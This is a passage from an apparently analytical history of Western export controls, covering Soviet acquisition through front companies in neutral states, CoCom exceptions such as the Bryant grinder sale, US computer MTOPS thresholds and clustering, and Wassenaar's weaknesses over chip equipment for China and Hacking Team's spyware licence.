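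Professional traders moved much of the controlled technology and took the legal risk. A trader would typically agree a contract in Moscow, where Western police could not watch, and receive payment by letter of credit. He would set up a company in Western Europe, order the machine from its maker as if for local use, and ship it on under a new description or to a new address. American officials had identified over 300 such firms in more than 30 countries, and thought many others had closed before anyone noticed them.

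Neutral states were convenient for such companies because they traded freely with the West and, being outside CoCom, might not have laws against sending listed goods east. A Viennese firm could buy an American computer lawfully and re-export it without breaking Austrian law, although re-exporting it without US permission would break American law. The Insider describes Austrian front companies that bought from firms such as IBM and Siemens, sometimes posing as service centres or research institutes registered in Yugoslavia, and sent the goods to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union. It puts their number at about a hundred but does not say who made the estimate. One CIA cable mentions a Japanese computer that went through West Germany and a Vienna company to Robotron in Dresden, but the cable is raw reporting from an informant.

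The best-documented case is that of Richard Mueller, a West German wanted at home and in the United States. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credits him with more than 75 firms in six countries and with deliveries worth at least tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. In late 1983 his companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers, made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation, and tried to send them to the Soviet Union. The computers were useful for designing chips.

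German customs officers stopped a shipment in Hamburg on 9 November, and US Treasury Secretary Donald Regan thanked his West German counterpart by letter. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that later that month Swedish police and customs were watching four crates from South Africa in the port of Helsingborg. The Insider's figures of 50 tons in Hamburg and 100 in Helsingborg are hard to reconcile with four crates. West Germany and Sweden seized much of the equipment, but Mueller had by then been in the business for about a decade.

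Sweden's own firms were also under suspicion. In November 1981 the business magazine Veckans Affärer ran two articles, one criticising the Swedish computer company Datasaab over a technology transfer case and the other reporting that the Swedish government had broken a technology agreement with the United States. A contents list of press translations released by the CIA includes both articles.

### Pressure on the neutrals

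In autumn 1982 two senior Pentagon officials, Fred Iklé and Richard Perle, publicly named Austria as a gateway for strategic technology. Rathkolb (2006) writes in *Austria* that this surprised Austrian diplomats and that the US State Department seems not to have been involved. The Commerce Department then restricted export licences for Austria. It said that 15 percent of the people and firms it had barred from exporting to the East were based there.

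The United States had leverage because Austria needed American technology. A state-linked Austrian steel group was setting up a chip factory with an American partner, and the US government attached strict conditions to the licences. In 1984 American officials warned the Austrians that they would be left with only "pastries and 1950s machinery" if they did not tighten their rules, according to *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019).

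Austria gave way in stages. Its first new law, which took effect in 1985, let officials monitor imports of goods on the CoCom list but did not apply the list to Austria's own exports. It also left a gap for goods passing through the country. Notes for a 1987 meeting between Reagan and the Austrian ambassador record that Austrian officials had "bent the rules" to stop one transit shipment, but that the same method later failed to stop much of a large consignment of computer equipment. The two governments agreed on transit controls that July. In 1988, six years after the Pentagon's accusation and with the Cold War nearly over, Austria amended its trade law to require licences for high-technology exports and give officials access to goods in transit.

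It is unclear how much technology went through Austria. American officials avoided dictating the details of the new law, which leads Rathkolb to suspect that the flow was modest, but they also had a diplomatic reason to hold back. *Austria and COCOM* (Stankovsky 1990) found that Austria delivered few technological goods to the East by international standards, though trade figures would probably miss cargo that crossed the country under false papers.

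Sweden had a defence ministry agency monitor whether companies kept American technology from reaching the Soviet bloc, and US officials accepted only licence applications the agency had approved. A Swedish government board had warned that an American embargo would return the country to the "horse and carriage" era. Perle linked a sale of night sights for anti-tank missiles to Finland's re-exports, and Finland tightened its rules on transit trade.

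The United States pressed Finland on export controls even though American officials repeatedly told the Finns that no substantial leaks had occurred there in the mid-1980s. Finland's security police had been more worried in 1979, when an internal memo referred to "substantial amounts" of embargoed technology passing through. One reason for the pressure, Perle told the Finns, was that allied governments and companies would be less willing to comply if the Soviet Union could simply buy from neutral states instead. A 1985 US law offered neutral states the same quick licensing as CoCom members if they adopted comparable controls. Once one neutral state had this status, firms in the others were at a disadvantage.

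Jensen-Eriksen found that big Finnish exporters largely cooperated, because they would have lost more by being cut off from American technology than they could gain from a forbidden sale. Smaller firms had less to lose, and some sold embargoed goods. This fits the earlier model of a seller's choice, in which the threat of a penalty has little effect on a company with few assets.

### Four estimates of the effect

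*Hard Then, Harder Now* brings together four well-known judgements on Soviet acquisition and CoCom, which measure different things.

| Who made it | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, 1978 | 2–5 years | The US lead in electronics, to which he thought controls had contributed |
| John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, 1982 | 75 percent | The share of militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands that had come through Soviet intelligence services |
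| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | From 10–12 years down to 4–6 | The change in the West's lead in microelectronics since the mid-1970s |
| Philip Hanson, author of a study of Soviet technology acquisition | "Probably" | Whether the embargo was an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities |

McMahon's figure is the share of the acquired technology that came through intelligence officers. It includes items they collected openly as well as those they stole, so it does not show that 75 percent came from breaches of CoCom's rules. It also does not measure how much the controls kept out. If CoCom had blocked 99 of every 100 items the Soviet Union wanted, intelligence officers could still have obtained 75 percent of the rest. The CIA also had a stake in the figure, because if foreign spies caused most of the problem, it would fall to intelligence agencies to address it.

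The Pentagon's figure comes closer to measuring an effect. By the Pentagon's estimate, Western machinery accounted for most of the Soviet advance in microelectronics. But the estimate was based on 2,500 or more major pieces of chipmaking equipment, including some that CoCom did not control, so part of the advance came from goods missing from the control lists. Until 1980, for instance, the Soviet Union could lawfully buy hundreds of tons of the purified silicon used to make chips.

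The white paper also argues for stricter controls. It does not name the agency that prepared it, but Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, hinted at its origin when he sent a copy to a correspondent, saying that the graphics and style might look familiar. Its detailed savings figures came from Soviet ministries, and it acknowledges that managers there tended to exaggerate their savings to look important. It nevertheless treats the totals as conservative.

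Mountain had a different interest, since he ran the controls and needed to show that they delayed the Soviets. His estimate also doesn't fit well with the later one from his own department. If the lead had shrunk steadily from 10–12 years in 1975 to 4–6 in 1985, it would have been about eight to ten years in 1978, well above his two to five. The two estimates probably compare different things, perhaps the best laboratory chips in one and mass-produced chips in the other. According to Weiss, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, Roald Sagdeev, later put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. Because these estimates differ so much, the claim that leaks halved the West's lead is less certain than its precise numbers make it seem.

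Hanson, an academic with no control programme to defend, gave the most cautious answer. Others have reached firmer but opposing conclusions. Rathkolb reports that senior US defence and diplomatic officials concluded in 1966 that the embargo had barely affected Soviet economic growth or military strength. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues that controls were critical to the West's victory, citing how closely Russia at the end of the Cold War resembled America in the early 1950s. Yet Marks also credits the Soviet Union's own decision to trade little with the West, and one would expect central planning to produce a backward consumer economy even without an embargo.

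### Getting technology and using it

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb the technology it obtained. The state judged factory managers by whether they met their output quotas. Installing a foreign process meant stopping production and risking the quota, and managers gained little if it succeeded. New processes also needed new materials and parts, often from enterprises the factory had no direct links with. Western firms had more reason to adopt new technology, because customers would pay for better products and competitors would take those customers if a firm fell behind.

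Some managers would not depart from their instructions at all. Managers at one chemical plant had the British suppliers change "open valve A" to an instruction to use both hands and turn the valve counterclockwise three times.

Copying also kept Soviet industry behind, because by the time engineers had taken a Western product apart, worked out how to make it and equipped a factory, Western firms had moved on. Soviet chipmakers copied one Intel processor so closely that they kept most of its part number. The Pentagon's white paper predicted that copying would soon get harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections in each new chip and master more difficult manufacturing steps. It forecast that the gap in microelectronics would widen again.

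The military sector, which had first claim on money, equipment and talented engineers, absorbed technology better. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved them about five years of development. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* claimed that the Soviet military turned new technology into working weapons in half the time the United States needed. The Pentagon, however, found that Western technology shortened some advanced research projects by up to two years but left the basic time to field a new weapon about the same. The gain was mostly in the quality of the weapons.

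Poor absorption may have made the controls more effective, so it does not show that they were useless. A country that can learn to build a machine from a single sample needs to evade the controls only once, but a country that can't must keep buying machines, spare parts and newer models, and each purchase gives customs officers another chance to stop it. Hanson found something similar in the Soviet chemical industry, where imports of Western plants led to lasting dependence. The same reasoning suggests that controls constrain a country less if it absorbs technology well, as China does.

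### How a leaky control can still delay a rival

An embargo can slow a buyer down even if the buyer eventually gets most of what it wants. Suppose the performance of the best chips doubles every two years and the buyer always gets them three years late, the average wait in the earlier calculation. Its newest chips will then always have about 35 percent of the performance of the best ones available (2^−1.5 ≈ 0.35), so it can't catch up by buying chips.

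Evasion also takes money and skilled people. In December 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told senior staff that CoCom's measures meant they needed new resources for buying high technology, according to Chronik der Mauer's *December 1983*. The goods were also less dependable. A smuggler could get a machine installed, but the buyer could hardly turn to the manufacturer if it broke down. After 1982 some of the goods were built to fail. Weiss thought the sabotage would work even if the KGB discovered it, since Soviet engineers would then distrust everything Line X brought them.

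The value of a delay depends on how fast the technology is improving and how long the product stays useful. Three years was a long time in microelectronics, but a delay of that length mattered much less for the milling machines in Leningrad, because a machine that arrived three years late could still cut quiet propellers for years.

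## How did licensed exceptions weaken CoCom and later computer controls?

The Soviet bloc could also get embargoed goods by ordering them openly and waiting for CoCom to approve the sale. In the mid-1970s the committee considered more than a thousand such requests a year and refused very few.

### How a member obtained an exception

CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Most of its work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, explains how members could sell the goods on it. List I contained the embargoed items. Members could license List II goods themselves up to a fixed quantity. They could also license List III goods themselves if they monitored how the buyer used them and told CoCom about the sale. A member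 needed an exception to sell anything on List I or to exceed a List II quota.

The firm's government presented the case at the weekly meeting in Paris, and the other governments studied it. American reviewers considered the technical specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. Approval had to be unanimous, so a single objection could stop a sale.

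The rules called for an answer within 18 days, with extensions if necessary. The United States missed the deadline most often, because five departments had to agree on its answer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that some American officials did not know the deadline existed. Some foreign firms suspected Washington of stalling their sales to help American competitors.

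A member could invoke its national interest and go ahead with a sale the committee had refused. A State Department official counted about 12 such cases in 30 years. Governments more often avoided a refusal by never submitting the case, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. The committee's statistics therefore leave out some of the most contentious sales.

### A thousand exceptions a year

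| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | US share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 41% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 44% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 43% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 39% |

Members withdrew the remaining requests or were still waiting for an answer. From 1971 to 1973, CoCom had approved only about 500 exceptions a year. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far faster than inflation.

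Outdated lists may explain part of the increase. CoCom usually revised its lists every three or four years. If computer performance doubled every two years, a limit that was right when set would be too low by a factor of 2.8 after three years (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8), and firms selling ordinary machines would need exceptions. Members reviewed the lists in 1974–75, and approvals fell by almost half in 1976. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since trade and politics were changing too.

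CoCom was stricter than its refusal rate of about 1 to 3 percent suggests. In 1976 members requested permission for sales worth $446 million and got it for $162 million. They withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, or about $5 million each, while the average approved sale was worth less than $200,000. Governments probably withdrew some of the large requests because they expected an objection.

About half of the exceptions that CoCom approved in these years were American, even though the United States had the longest national control list and a reputation for strictness. One reason is that American firms led the world in computers, which made up at least half the value of approved exceptions each year from 1973 to 1977, excluding a few very large deals that fell through.

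CoCom refused 101 requests between 1974 and 1977, none of them American. In 1977, the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed. The US government reviewed its own firms' cases before sending them to CoCom, which must have removed some weak ones. Even so, the other members seem to have rarely vetoed American sales.

### The ball-bearing machines

The Bryant Grinder sale of 1972 is the most disputed approval of the détente years. It seems to have been an exception only to American controls, because the US had recently tried and failed to get CoCom to restrict such machines.

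GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) describes how the decision changed. In 1961 the Commerce Department had revoked licences for similar machines because they could make precision bearings for weapons. In spring 1972, shortly before President Nixon visited Moscow, a committee of US agencies unanimously recommended another refusal. After his return, officials reopened the case on the grounds that the Soviet Union could buy comparable machines elsewhere. A Commerce technician went to a Swiss factory, watched American and Swiss grinders run side by side, and judged them equivalent. The Defense Department then dropped its objection without considering whether Switzerland might agree to stop selling.

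The committee already had evidence of foreign suppliers when it recommended refusal, so the Swiss visit can hardly explain the reversal by itself. Nixon's stated policy also did not allow foreign availability to justify exports that would significantly help the Soviet military. The administration's wish for more trade with Moscow probably mattered more.

*Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981), a study for the research organisation RAND, puts the sale at 168 machines. The machines made tiny ball bearings that have civilian uses, such as in aircraft, but are also needed for the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. Less than a year after the approval, the Soviet Union began flight tests of missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Critics, including a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said Soviet industry could not have produced the missiles without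 the machines.

US intelligence agencies later concluded that the grinders had arrived too late to be crucial to developing those missiles. The Soviet Union had also bought similar machines from other countries before 1972, and some American firms were by then using Japanese grinders instead of Bryant's. But Soviet factories still finished many bearings by hand and rejected a large share of them. A DIA official told Congress that the Soviet Union had flown fairly good gyroscopes before the sale, but that one missile programme alone would need a large production capacity. The sale therefore does not appear to have made the missiles possible, but the machines may have helped Soviet industry make good bearings in large numbers, much as the Toshiba machines may have done for propellers.

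Soviet industry soon replaced the imports. According to Soviet newspapers, which had reason to exaggerate, a Leningrad factory tested six grinders in about 1974: two from Bryant, two exact copies and two of its own design. All six passed. Production of the domestic machines reached 234 in 1979, and the Soviet Union no longer needed imports. The Soviet leadership had decided in 1971, before the United States approved the sale, to try to replace imports. The sale therefore did not prompt the project, though it may have supplied machines to copy.

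### How one exception encouraged the next

When reviewers treat foreign availability as a reason to approve a sale, each approval strengthens the case for another. In 1972 a US firm wanted to sell computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union's Kama River truck plant. According to GAO, the officials reviewing the case noted that CoCom had already granted another member exceptions for such machines, and they listed Sweden, West Germany and Italy as possible suppliers. West Germany and Italy were CoCom members, so the United States could have opposed their sales through CoCom.

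Members also retaliated against one another's refusals. In 1978 the US government wanted to let an American firm sell a laser with welding equipment to a Moscow car factory. Another CoCom member objected because the United States had recently blocked that member's sale of the same type of equipment to the same factory. The US government withdrew the request, and in 1979 it licensed two lasers without the welding parts. Those parts needed no licence, so the factory could have bought them separately. A member that expects such retaliation has a reason to approve a rival's doubtful sale and ask for the same favour later.

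Approvals could also cause resentment, as a sale to Poland shows. In March 1972 Nixon overruled the Commerce and Defense departments and dropped American objections to other members' sales of chip-making technology to Poland. A foreign firm won the contract. US officials suspected that its package included American equipment, but the firm's papers listed no brand names, and its government had always refused to supply them. Visitors later saw American technology in Polish factories but could not establish who had sent it.

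*Multilateral Export Control Policy* reports that American businessmen often cited a French sale of chip technology to Poland as evidence that allies followed looser rules. This was probably the same sale that the American president had allowed.

### What exceptions were good for

CoCom might not have survived without exceptions. US officials feared that pressing for major changes would destroy it. In the early years, exceptions also let the United States avoid punishing its allies. Under the Battle Act, a US law, countries that exported embargoed goods to communist states risked losing aid. If CoCom had approved a sale, the president could cite that approval to justify continuing aid. The United States never ended aid under the act.

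Exceptions also limited the damage from control lists that were too long. Galeev and Sastry note that CoCom restricted even typewriters in its early years. Gustafson argues that controls work best on technology that would soon give the Soviet Union a military advantage and in which the United States clearly leads other Western suppliers. Controls on other technology bring less benefit and cause more quarrels with allies. In 1979 the United States exported $183 million in high-technology goods to the Soviet Union, about a tenth of the value of the advanced machinery that West Germany, France and Japan together sold there. *Hard Then, Harder Now* likewise argues that allies and firms are more likely to comply with selective controls.

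An approval can also carry conditions. In 1975 the United States licensed a large computer for the Kama River foundry. Officials wanted the American supplier to keep staff at the foundry for four or five years and report how the computer was used. The supplier feared that Soviet authorities would accuse its employees of spying, so the US government agreed to let a representative of Kama River, the buyer, write the monthly reports, with the supplier countersigning them. The Commerce Department could not find the licence when GAO later looked for it, so it is unclear whether all the safeguards ever became binding.

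These arguments justify exceptions for typewriters much better than for Poland's chip technology, which helped a Soviet ally move from pilot to mass production.

### Computer thresholds and ordinary products

Computers were hard to list because they improved quickly. By the 1990s the US rules relied mainly on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer above the limit for its destination needed a licence.

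A limit on speed can miss a machine that suits a particular military task. In 1970 the US government licensed five systems for processing underground surveys in the search for Soviet oil. Reviewers found the equipment's speed mostly well within existing limits, but they overlooked that its array processors, which handle large sets of signals quickly, could also help find submarines.

Ordinary products were a more persistent problem. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, and tier 2 countries could receive computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without one. Tier 3 had about 50 members, including Russia, China, India and Israel, with a lower limit for military and weapons-related buyers than for civilian ones. The rules barred almost all computer exports to tier 4, which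 included Iran and Iraq. Presidents later raised the tier 3 limits steeply, as these selected changes show.

| Date | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit doubled about every 15 months on average. The 1996 changes drew on a Stanford University study, which argued that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that 7,000-MTOPS computers would be too by 1997. It reasoned that a computer model becomes hard to track once makers have sold many units through dealers and customers have started replacing them. When a model has been on the market for about two years, the original seller may not know where the old machines have gone.

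GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for giving no empirical evidence that control was impossible. GAO found that American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and that the few Japanese, German and British competitors faced similar controls at home. Russia and China therefore could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. On this evidence, the 1996 limits were looser than foreign competition required.

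By 2000 officials were basing limits on what the industry expected to sell in the next six months. Computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001, so the new limit was 28,000. This spared officials from licensing common office equipment, but it also meant the controls would never restrict what the mass market was about to supply.

The government could even raise the limit before computers that powerful were widely sold. The president justified the 190,000 MTOPS limit by predicting that ten companies would sell machines of roughly that power in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them was making such a machine. The prediction had come from the industry, which worried about losing the Chinese market, and the Commerce Department had not formally checked it.

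The government had a security argument as well as a commercial one. In its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, described a strong technology industry as critical to national security. Sales abroad help pay for the next generation of computers, which the US military also uses.

### Letting sellers judge the buyer

Under the 1996 rules, the exporter decided whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian, and could ship civilian buyers computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without applying for a licence. The number of computer export licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

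In autumn 1996 Silicon Graphics, a California computer maker, sold four machines worth $650,000 without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, a leading Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, reports that the buyer gave its official name, which described it as a technical physics institute, and said it would model the spread of radioactive pollution. Silicon Graphics checked that the institute was not on the government's list of denied parties, but a Commerce Department spokesperson said this was not enough because the law required the firm to know its customer.

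The customer was not hard to identify. Milhollin (1997) criticized the looser rules in *Selling US Supercomputers*, his testimony to Congress. He pointed to a 1995 Commerce Department guide that listed the laboratory's product line as the "development of nuclear weapons". But he also blamed the department. Government nuclear experts had asked it to send computer makers a list of sensitive sites, and it had refused because US policy was not to name such sites in friendly countries.

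Two competitors had applied for permission to sell similar machines to Russian weapons laboratories. GAO's *Export Controls* (1997) records that the Commerce Department returned their applications without a decision, saying it needed more information about the intended use. Both lost the business to a firm that had relied on its own judgement instead of applying.

One of those applicants was IBM, whose Moscow subsidiary sold 17 computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, another Russian weapons laboratory. Miller (1998), in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales*, reports that the subsidiary told headquarters the computers were for oil-field research. The subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million criminal fine, and Russia declined to return the machines. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine and, according to the Bureau of Industry and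 Security, a civil penalty of $182,000 that also covered other violations. Together, the two penalties were about 1.8 times the value of the Russian sale. At the 20 percent profit margin assumed for Toshiba Machine, Silicon Graphics could have expected to profit from the sale if it had put its chance of being penalised below 11 percent.

The public learned of the two sales because Russia's atomic energy minister announced them at a press conference in January 1997. A buyer that said nothing might have kept them secret for much longer.

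Even a careful exporter would have found some buyers hard to classify. Silicon Graphics also sold a computer of about 6,000 MTOPS to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and said the sale needed no licence. The academy did civilian research, but Milhollin listed its work on missiles, torpedoes and uranium enrichment. The academy also made the computer available to major scientific institutes across China, so the firm would have had to classify every user as well as the owner.

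Congress partly reversed the policy in a law that took effect in 1998. Exporters had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 buyer, and the Defense, Energy or State Department could require a licence by objecting within 10 days. Officials also had to visit each of these computers after delivery. GAO noted that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and that China had not allowed such visits.

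### Why clusters defeated a limit on single machines

Russian and US officials disagreed about how much Chelyabinsk-70 gained from its new computers. The Russian minister said they gave his weapons designers ten times as much computing power. The US Energy Department estimated a smaller gain because it assumed the laboratory could have linked nearly all its personal computers together. Milhollin thought this assumption unrealistic, and added that the department depended on Silicon Graphics computers for its own nuclear work.

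Linking computers this way, known as clustering, soon became much easier. The user divides a calculation into parts, gives one to each machine and combines the results over a network. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the tier 3 limit was 28,000. Twenty machines of 3,500 MTOPS, each of which could be exported without a licence, would reach that total.

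Adding up the ratings exaggerates what a cluster can do, because some steps must wait for others. If a share s of the work cannot be divided, n machines finish the whole calculation faster than one machine by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5 percent of the work cannot be divided among the 20 machines, the factor is about 10. The cluster performs like a single computer of about 36,000 MTOPS, which is roughly half its nominal power but still above the limit of 28,000. Time spent passing data over the network would reduce this further. For work that is harder to divide, the cluster could easily fall below the limit.

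Clusters were also harder to run than to build. Without suitable software from a computer maker, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Still, scientists at the US weapons laboratory in Los Alamos said people in China and India knew how to build clusters. An Indian computing centre on the US Entity List was already advertising its own cluster design.

The State Department held that clusters had made effective control impossible, but the Defense Department concluded in a 2001 analysis that a cluster could not match a single powerful computer. GAO added that countries of concern had struggled to build their own machines with performance between the old and new limits, and that the higher limit would let them buy these machines freely. The controls probably still slowed work that needed fast communication between processors, but did little to stop work that users could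 easily divide among computers.

The MTOPS rating was also a poor measure of a single computer's capability. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the machine could fetch data from memory, so two equally capable computers could fall on different sides of the limit. The United States still kept the measure when it raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. The other Wassenaar members had not agreed to the increase, and State Department officials warned that acting without their agreement might make it harder to reach consensus on other controls.

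## What does Wassenaar leave to each government?

The United States could raise its computer limit in 2002 without the other Wassenaar members' agreement because members' commitments are political and have no legal force. Under the Initial Elements, the founding text included in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), members keep a common control list and tell one another about some of their licensing decisions. The decision to allow or refuse an export remains the "sole responsibility" of the exporting government.

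### What members promise

Members undertake to control every item on the list, but even this commitment differs between members. Under a footnote, Russia and Ukraine treat the dual-use list as a reference to help them choose which goods to control. The footnote also included France until 2009, when France asked the other members to remove its name.

The dual-use list has a basic level and two annexes, for "sensitive" and "very sensitive" items. How much a member must report depends on the level.

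| Level of the item | Licences refused | Licences approved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Totals, twice a year | No report |
| Sensitive and very sensitive | Each refusal, within 60 days | Totals, twice a year |

When a member refuses an export of a sensitive item, it reports the buyer, any middlemen, the stated end use and the reason for refusing. For approvals, it reports the item, the quantity and the destination country, but not the buyer. Members also promise "extreme vigilance" for very sensitive items, though each applies its own conditions.

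Wassenaar's reporting duties cover only exports to countries outside the arrangement. A member that licenses the export of a very sensitive item to Russia, which is also a member, doesn't have to report it to the others. Members may volunteer more information, but they keep everything they exchange confidential, so outsiders can't check who reports what.

The text of the Wassenaar Arrangement does not require a member to refuse sales to any particular country, or to consult the other members before approving a sale. In 2002 GAO described an informal understanding that exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea deserved special scrutiny. Russia's representative nevertheless said his government considered Iran a "normal country" for export control purposes.

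### Why a refusal doesn't bind the other members

Suppose the United States refuses to license a sensitive machine for a Chinese institute. It must tell the other members who the buyer was and why it refused. The German government then knows about the risk, but it can still let a German firm sell the institute the same machine. It must tell the other members if it approves an "essentially identical" deal within three years of the refusal. It should do so within 30 days and must do so within 60, so the machine may already be in China when they find out.

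There is no such duty for basic items. The refusing government reports only totals, without naming the buyer, so another government may approve the same sale without knowing it was refused.

Wassenaar lacks a "no undercut" rule, under which members would agree not to license a sale that another member had refused within a set period. A senior Wassenaar official told GAO that only such a rule could realistically relieve the pressure on governments to approve a sale before a competitor got it. But it would also make each member's refusals binding on all the others. A government that regarded China as a market had little reason to let Washington decide which Chinese customers its firms could serve.

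### How one objection works under each regime

Each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to allow a sale, whereas in CoCom a single objection could stop one. Changing the list of controlled technologies requires consensus, so a single state can keep a new technology off it.

A small calculation shows how much the sales rule matters. Suppose firms in four member states make the same machine, and each government, deciding independently, has an 80 percent chance of refusing a certain buyer. The chance that all four refuse is

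0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent

so the buyer finds a willing supplier 59 percent of the time. If all four had to approve, as under CoCom, the sale would go ahead only about once in 600 cases (0.2⁴ = 0.16 percent). Real governments influence one another, and CoCom's members sometimes traded favours, so the true difference was smaller.

The contrast between CoCom and Wassenaar was also less sharp in practice. Governments did not bring every sale to CoCom, as the Toshiba case showed, and new controls could fail there too, as the one on ball-bearing grinders did. CoCom's real advantage was its members' power over one another's sales of goods already on the list.

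### Chipmaking equipment for China

In a 2002 investigation of how China had obtained modern chipmaking equipment, GAO estimated that Chinese chip manufacturing had been seven to ten years behind American manufacturing in 1986 and was now at most two years behind. Foreign firms had built or co-financed all eight of China's newest large plants. Wassenaar's list covered equipment that could make chips with features of 0.50 micron (half a thousandth of a millimetre), but European, Japanese and American officials were all licensing equipment at least two generations more advanced.

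GAO concluded that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy the equipment, because the United States was the only member concerned about these purchases. Members broadly agreed that they should refuse a sale only if the item was critical for military purposes and was going to a state that might undermine security or stability. They disagreed about whether China was such a state.

In the clearest case of undercutting, the US government refused in May 1998 to let Emcore, a New Jersey firm, sell a crystal-growing machine to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute because it feared military use. Such machines grow thin layers of crystal from gases to make special semiconductors, including some for missiles and satellites. After the refusal, the German firm Aixtron sold the institute equivalent equipment. The United States protested formally to Germany, as it did several times over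 this issue, but Germany had broken no Wassenaar rule.

The crystal-growing machines were also the only kind of chipmaking machine for which members had agreed to report approved sales. Members had made no such commitment for the other 25 entries for electronics production equipment, or for 97 percent of all electronics entries. GAO found that even these reports had too little detail to show what the equipment could do or what the buyer wanted it for.

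Another case is harder to classify because it may have involved either undercutting or diversion. The United States had refused to license two controlled gases for the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing, but GAO's investigators saw the institute using them. An official there said the institute bought the gases from European and Japanese companies. GAO did not verify this, and the US Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting chemicals, including these two gases, to China.

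The United States was not very strict itself. From fiscal year 1997 to 2000, its officials reviewed licence applications for nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials for China. By value, they refused 0.4 percent of the equipment and 0.5 percent of the materials, or roughly $7 million. They returned more applications without a decision, including 28 percent of the materials by value. A no-undercut rule would have stopped foreign firms from making the few sales Washington refused, but it would not have affected the much larger trade that Washington and its allies all approved.

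Chip equipment makers also struggled to name many sales they had lost to licence refusals. When GAO asked for examples, they gave six, and GAO could confirm two. One was the Emcore sale. In the other, American officials took so long to decide on the licence, without refusing it, that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC cancelled its order with the California firm ETEC and bought a Swedish machine. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

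American licences usually limited which chips the buyer could make and whom it could sell them to. In the previous five years, US officials in China had not checked whether any buyer of chipmaking equipment was obeying these limits. The Chinese government decided when inspections could take place, and most of those it allowed were of computers whose export the United States no longer controlled.

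American officials disagreed about what the controls were for. Two of them told GAO that the practice was to keep China at least two generations behind the leading commercial manufacturers. The Commerce, Defense and State departments replied that they had no such policy and judged each application individually, although Commerce's comments also described limiting some exports in this way. Without a clear aim, the US government would have struggled to persuade Germany to adopt the same one.

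### Italy's licence for Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments spyware that could read all the data on a device and take over its camera. In March 2014 the campaign group Privacy International asked the Italian authorities to make the company seek permission for each export. Privacy International cited findings by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, that the users included Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt.

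Italy required Hacking Team to get an export licence under a "catch-all" control, which lets a government require a licence for goods that are not on the control list. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* describes how the company fought back by warning its friends among senior officials and in the security agencies that the requirement could destroy it.

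Wassenaar's members had meanwhile added this kind of software to their list in December 2013, and the EU's matching rules took effect in January 2015. In April 2015, Italy's economic development ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence. According to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*, the licence let the company sell without further approval in 46 countries, including Canada and Japan but also Egypt, Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain. The company still had to tell the ministry where its exports went. Italy had controlled the spyware more tightly before the common list covered it than afterwards.

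A few months later hackers broke into Hacking Team's systems and published its customer list. The ministry did not withdraw the company's licence until spring 2016, when the licence had about two years left to run, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). By then Italy was in a bitter dispute with Egypt over the torture and murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher.

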